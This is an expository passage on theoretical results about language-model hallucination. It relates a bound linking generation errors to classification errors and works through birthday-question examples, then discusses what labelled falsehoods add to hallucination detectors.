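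Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them. This seems to contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result, but the generator has a different task in each case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is allowed to generate only a small, safe part of the truth, much like a system that answers a few questions from a database and otherwise says that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues consider a base model, which has had only its initial training on text and must match the whole distribution of that text.

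They turn the base model into a true/false classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test statements come from the valid training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen at random. Then

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

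Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to statements above the cut-off. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower its loss.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. In the version of the theorem for prompts, the ratio of valid to wrong responses is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of the test statements, the model must hallucinate on at least 39.5% minus δ of its answers.

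The inequality also implies that if a base model rarely hallucinates, the classifier's error rate must be low. If the model hallucinates on 10% of its answers and δ is 0.02, the classifier is wrong on at most about 6% of the test. A model can therefore distinguish truths from random errors without having seen a labelled falsehood. This is consistent with the first theorem of Karbasi and colleagues, because a low average error rate is a much weaker requirement than eventually being right about every possible model.

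A practical detector must catch errors that are harder to detect than random ones. A model most often produces the falsehoods to which it assigns a high probability, and this classifier would label many of them valid. The theorem therefore does not show that a model can recognize its own hallucinations.

Learning theory suggests that labelled falsehoods can help a detector recognize new errors when those errors follow a pattern, such as a tendency to add details that the source lacks. Birthdays follow no such pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Labelling one date as false eliminates only one of 365 possibilities, whereas one true statement gives the answer. For facts like these, a detector gains more from a source text or a web search than from more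 labelled falsehoods.
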